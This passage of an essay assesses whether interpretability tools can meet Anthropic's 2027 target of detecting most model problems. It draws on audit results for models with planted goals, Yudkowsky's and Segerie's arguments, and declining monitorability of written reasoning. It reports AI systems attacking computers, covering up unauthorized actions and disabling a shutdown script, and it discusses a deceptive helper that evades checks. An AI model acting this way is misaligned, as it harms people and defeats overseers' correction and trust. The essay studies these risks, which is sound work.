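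### Where the 2027 target stands

Anthropic had not reached Amodei's target by early December 2026. He did not specify whether "by 2027" meant the start or the end of that year, or how to tell whether a tool had found "most" of a model's problems. But in the available tests, tools fell well short of reliable detection. AI auditors using natural language autoencoders missed the planted goal in most attempts. The best tools in AuditBench succeeded only about half the time, and they did not examine the models' internals. The audits that caught all three sabotaging models are more encouraging, though those models had not learned to hide.

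Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed direction. For years it mainly tried to understand models fully by splitting them into parts and describing how the parts interact. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026), the team now focuses on work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. For work begun that day, the 6-to-18-month window would run from June 2027 to June 2028, partly beyond the target.

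One reason for the change is a demand for investigations. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Lindsey writes that the team has invested heavily in finding out what models were "thinking" in such cases and what caused their decisions. Interpretability is useful for these investigations, but they happen after the harm. A tool that reliably detected most problems should have revealed many of these tendencies beforehand.

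"We need to slow down," Amodei said of AI development in September, in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). As her article's title indicates, Ball reads his essay from the same month as a request for two more years to understand the models, which would mean until September 2028. It is too early to judge Amodei's bet on a full "MRI for AI" between 2030 and 2035, but the 2027 goal now looks unlikely to be met.

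Companies are still interested in the field. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire, an interpretability startup, about an acquisition or partnership.

### Whether finding the danger is enough

In point 26 of "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky argues that finding a problem in an AI system does not give researchers a way to remove it. In his example, they discover that a medium-strength system is planning to kill people, so they know not to run it, but they still don't know how to build a stronger system without such a plan. If one company refuses to run the system, a less careful rival may build its own two years later.

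Finding the cause of a problem can sometimes help developers fix it, as it did with Claude's Russian answers. But those came from a few faulty training examples, which are much easier to remove than a goal that arises from how developers train all their capable models. Knowing the source of such a goal would not give them another way to train.

A better reply is that a reliable detector would let researchers train many systems of medium strength in different ways and see which methods avoid the dangerous plan, while mistakes are still survivable. This would provide some of the repeated attempts that Yudkowsky thinks people will lack. Researchers might still end up selecting methods that hide the plan from the detector, and a method that works at medium strength could fail at greater strength. Point 26 is therefore right that detection does not solve the problem, but it is too pessimistic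 if it implies that detection helps little.

Evidence can also change what companies do. Amodei wrote in 2025 that the debate about deceptive AI relied on vague theory because nobody had caught a model "red-handed" outside artificial experiments. By September 2026 he wanted to slow down. Ball attributes this to AI systems now helping to build their successors, and to an incident in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. That evidence came from behaviour, but interpretability would be most valuable for a model that has a dangerous plan and has not yet acted on it.

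None of this stops a rival. Amodei's lead of one or two years is about as long as the delay in Yudkowsky's example, so they disagree mainly about whether the careful developer could find a solution in that time. The slow progress towards the 2027 target is some evidence for Yudkowsky's view.

### Whether other methods do better

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie doubts that interpretability is worth much even for present systems. In his 2023 *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, he argues that whatever people want to achieve with interpretability, they can probably achieve better without it. He thinks this is especially true of countering deceptive models. He also complains that interpretability mostly explains behavior people have already observed and rarely predicts anything new.

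An investigation at Google DeepMind supports him. Researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro that it would shut down before it had finished a set of mathematics problems, and the model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looked like resistance to human control. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown did, it always complied. They had planned to examine the model's internals if necessary, but didn't have to.

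Several replies to Segerie answer only part of his argument. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, by Christopher Potts of Stanford University, argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and biologists have not given up on understanding living things. This is a reason to think we can understand neural networks, but Segerie questions whether doing so is useful. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* accepts much of his pessimism about reverse-engineering but argues that he wrongly extends it to more modest ways of studying internals. It adds that a speculative project can deserve some resources even without a clear path to a benefit.

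The best reply is to cite cases where internal methods revealed something new. Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 exposed a misleading test result, and the progress measures for modular addition are another example. There are still few such cases, and researchers have not often tested whether a serious attempt using behaviour alone would get the same result.

The comparison is also changing, because reading a model's written reasoning works only while the model writes its reasoning down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Segerie's advice to use other methods was therefore stronger in 2023 than it is now. But this does not make interpretability reliable. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns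 that tools which describe activations in words may invent the thoughts that people want to monitor.

### The lack of a single human level

The reply also assumes that people can tell when a system is near human level. Abilities are too uneven for one threshold to work.

The plan needs a system that is good enough at research to help with its successor, but not so good at deception that people cannot check its work. Suppose that, to be helpful, a system must score at least 70 for research, and that people can catch it lying only if it scores below 60 for deception. A system that scores 80 for research and 50 for deception is suitable, but one with those scores reversed is unhelpful and dangerous, even though its average is the same. If the two abilities rise together, there may be no suitable system.

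Developers could measure the relevant abilities separately and ignore the average. They could also check the helper's work by planting problems in a test model to see whether the helper finds them, or by intervening on the successor to test the helper's explanations. A dishonest helper might pass these checks and lie only about the real problem, but it would have to know which cases were tests.

Anthropic takes a similar approach to measurement. The first claim in its August 2026 risk assessment is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but the assessment lists as a limitation that these may be stronger than the company believes. Such capabilities depend partly on reasoning without writing anything down, which had improved markedly in Mythos 5.2 by December. According to Amodei, AI systems across the industry are already helping to build the next generation, so developers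 have begun the later steps of the plan before completing the first.
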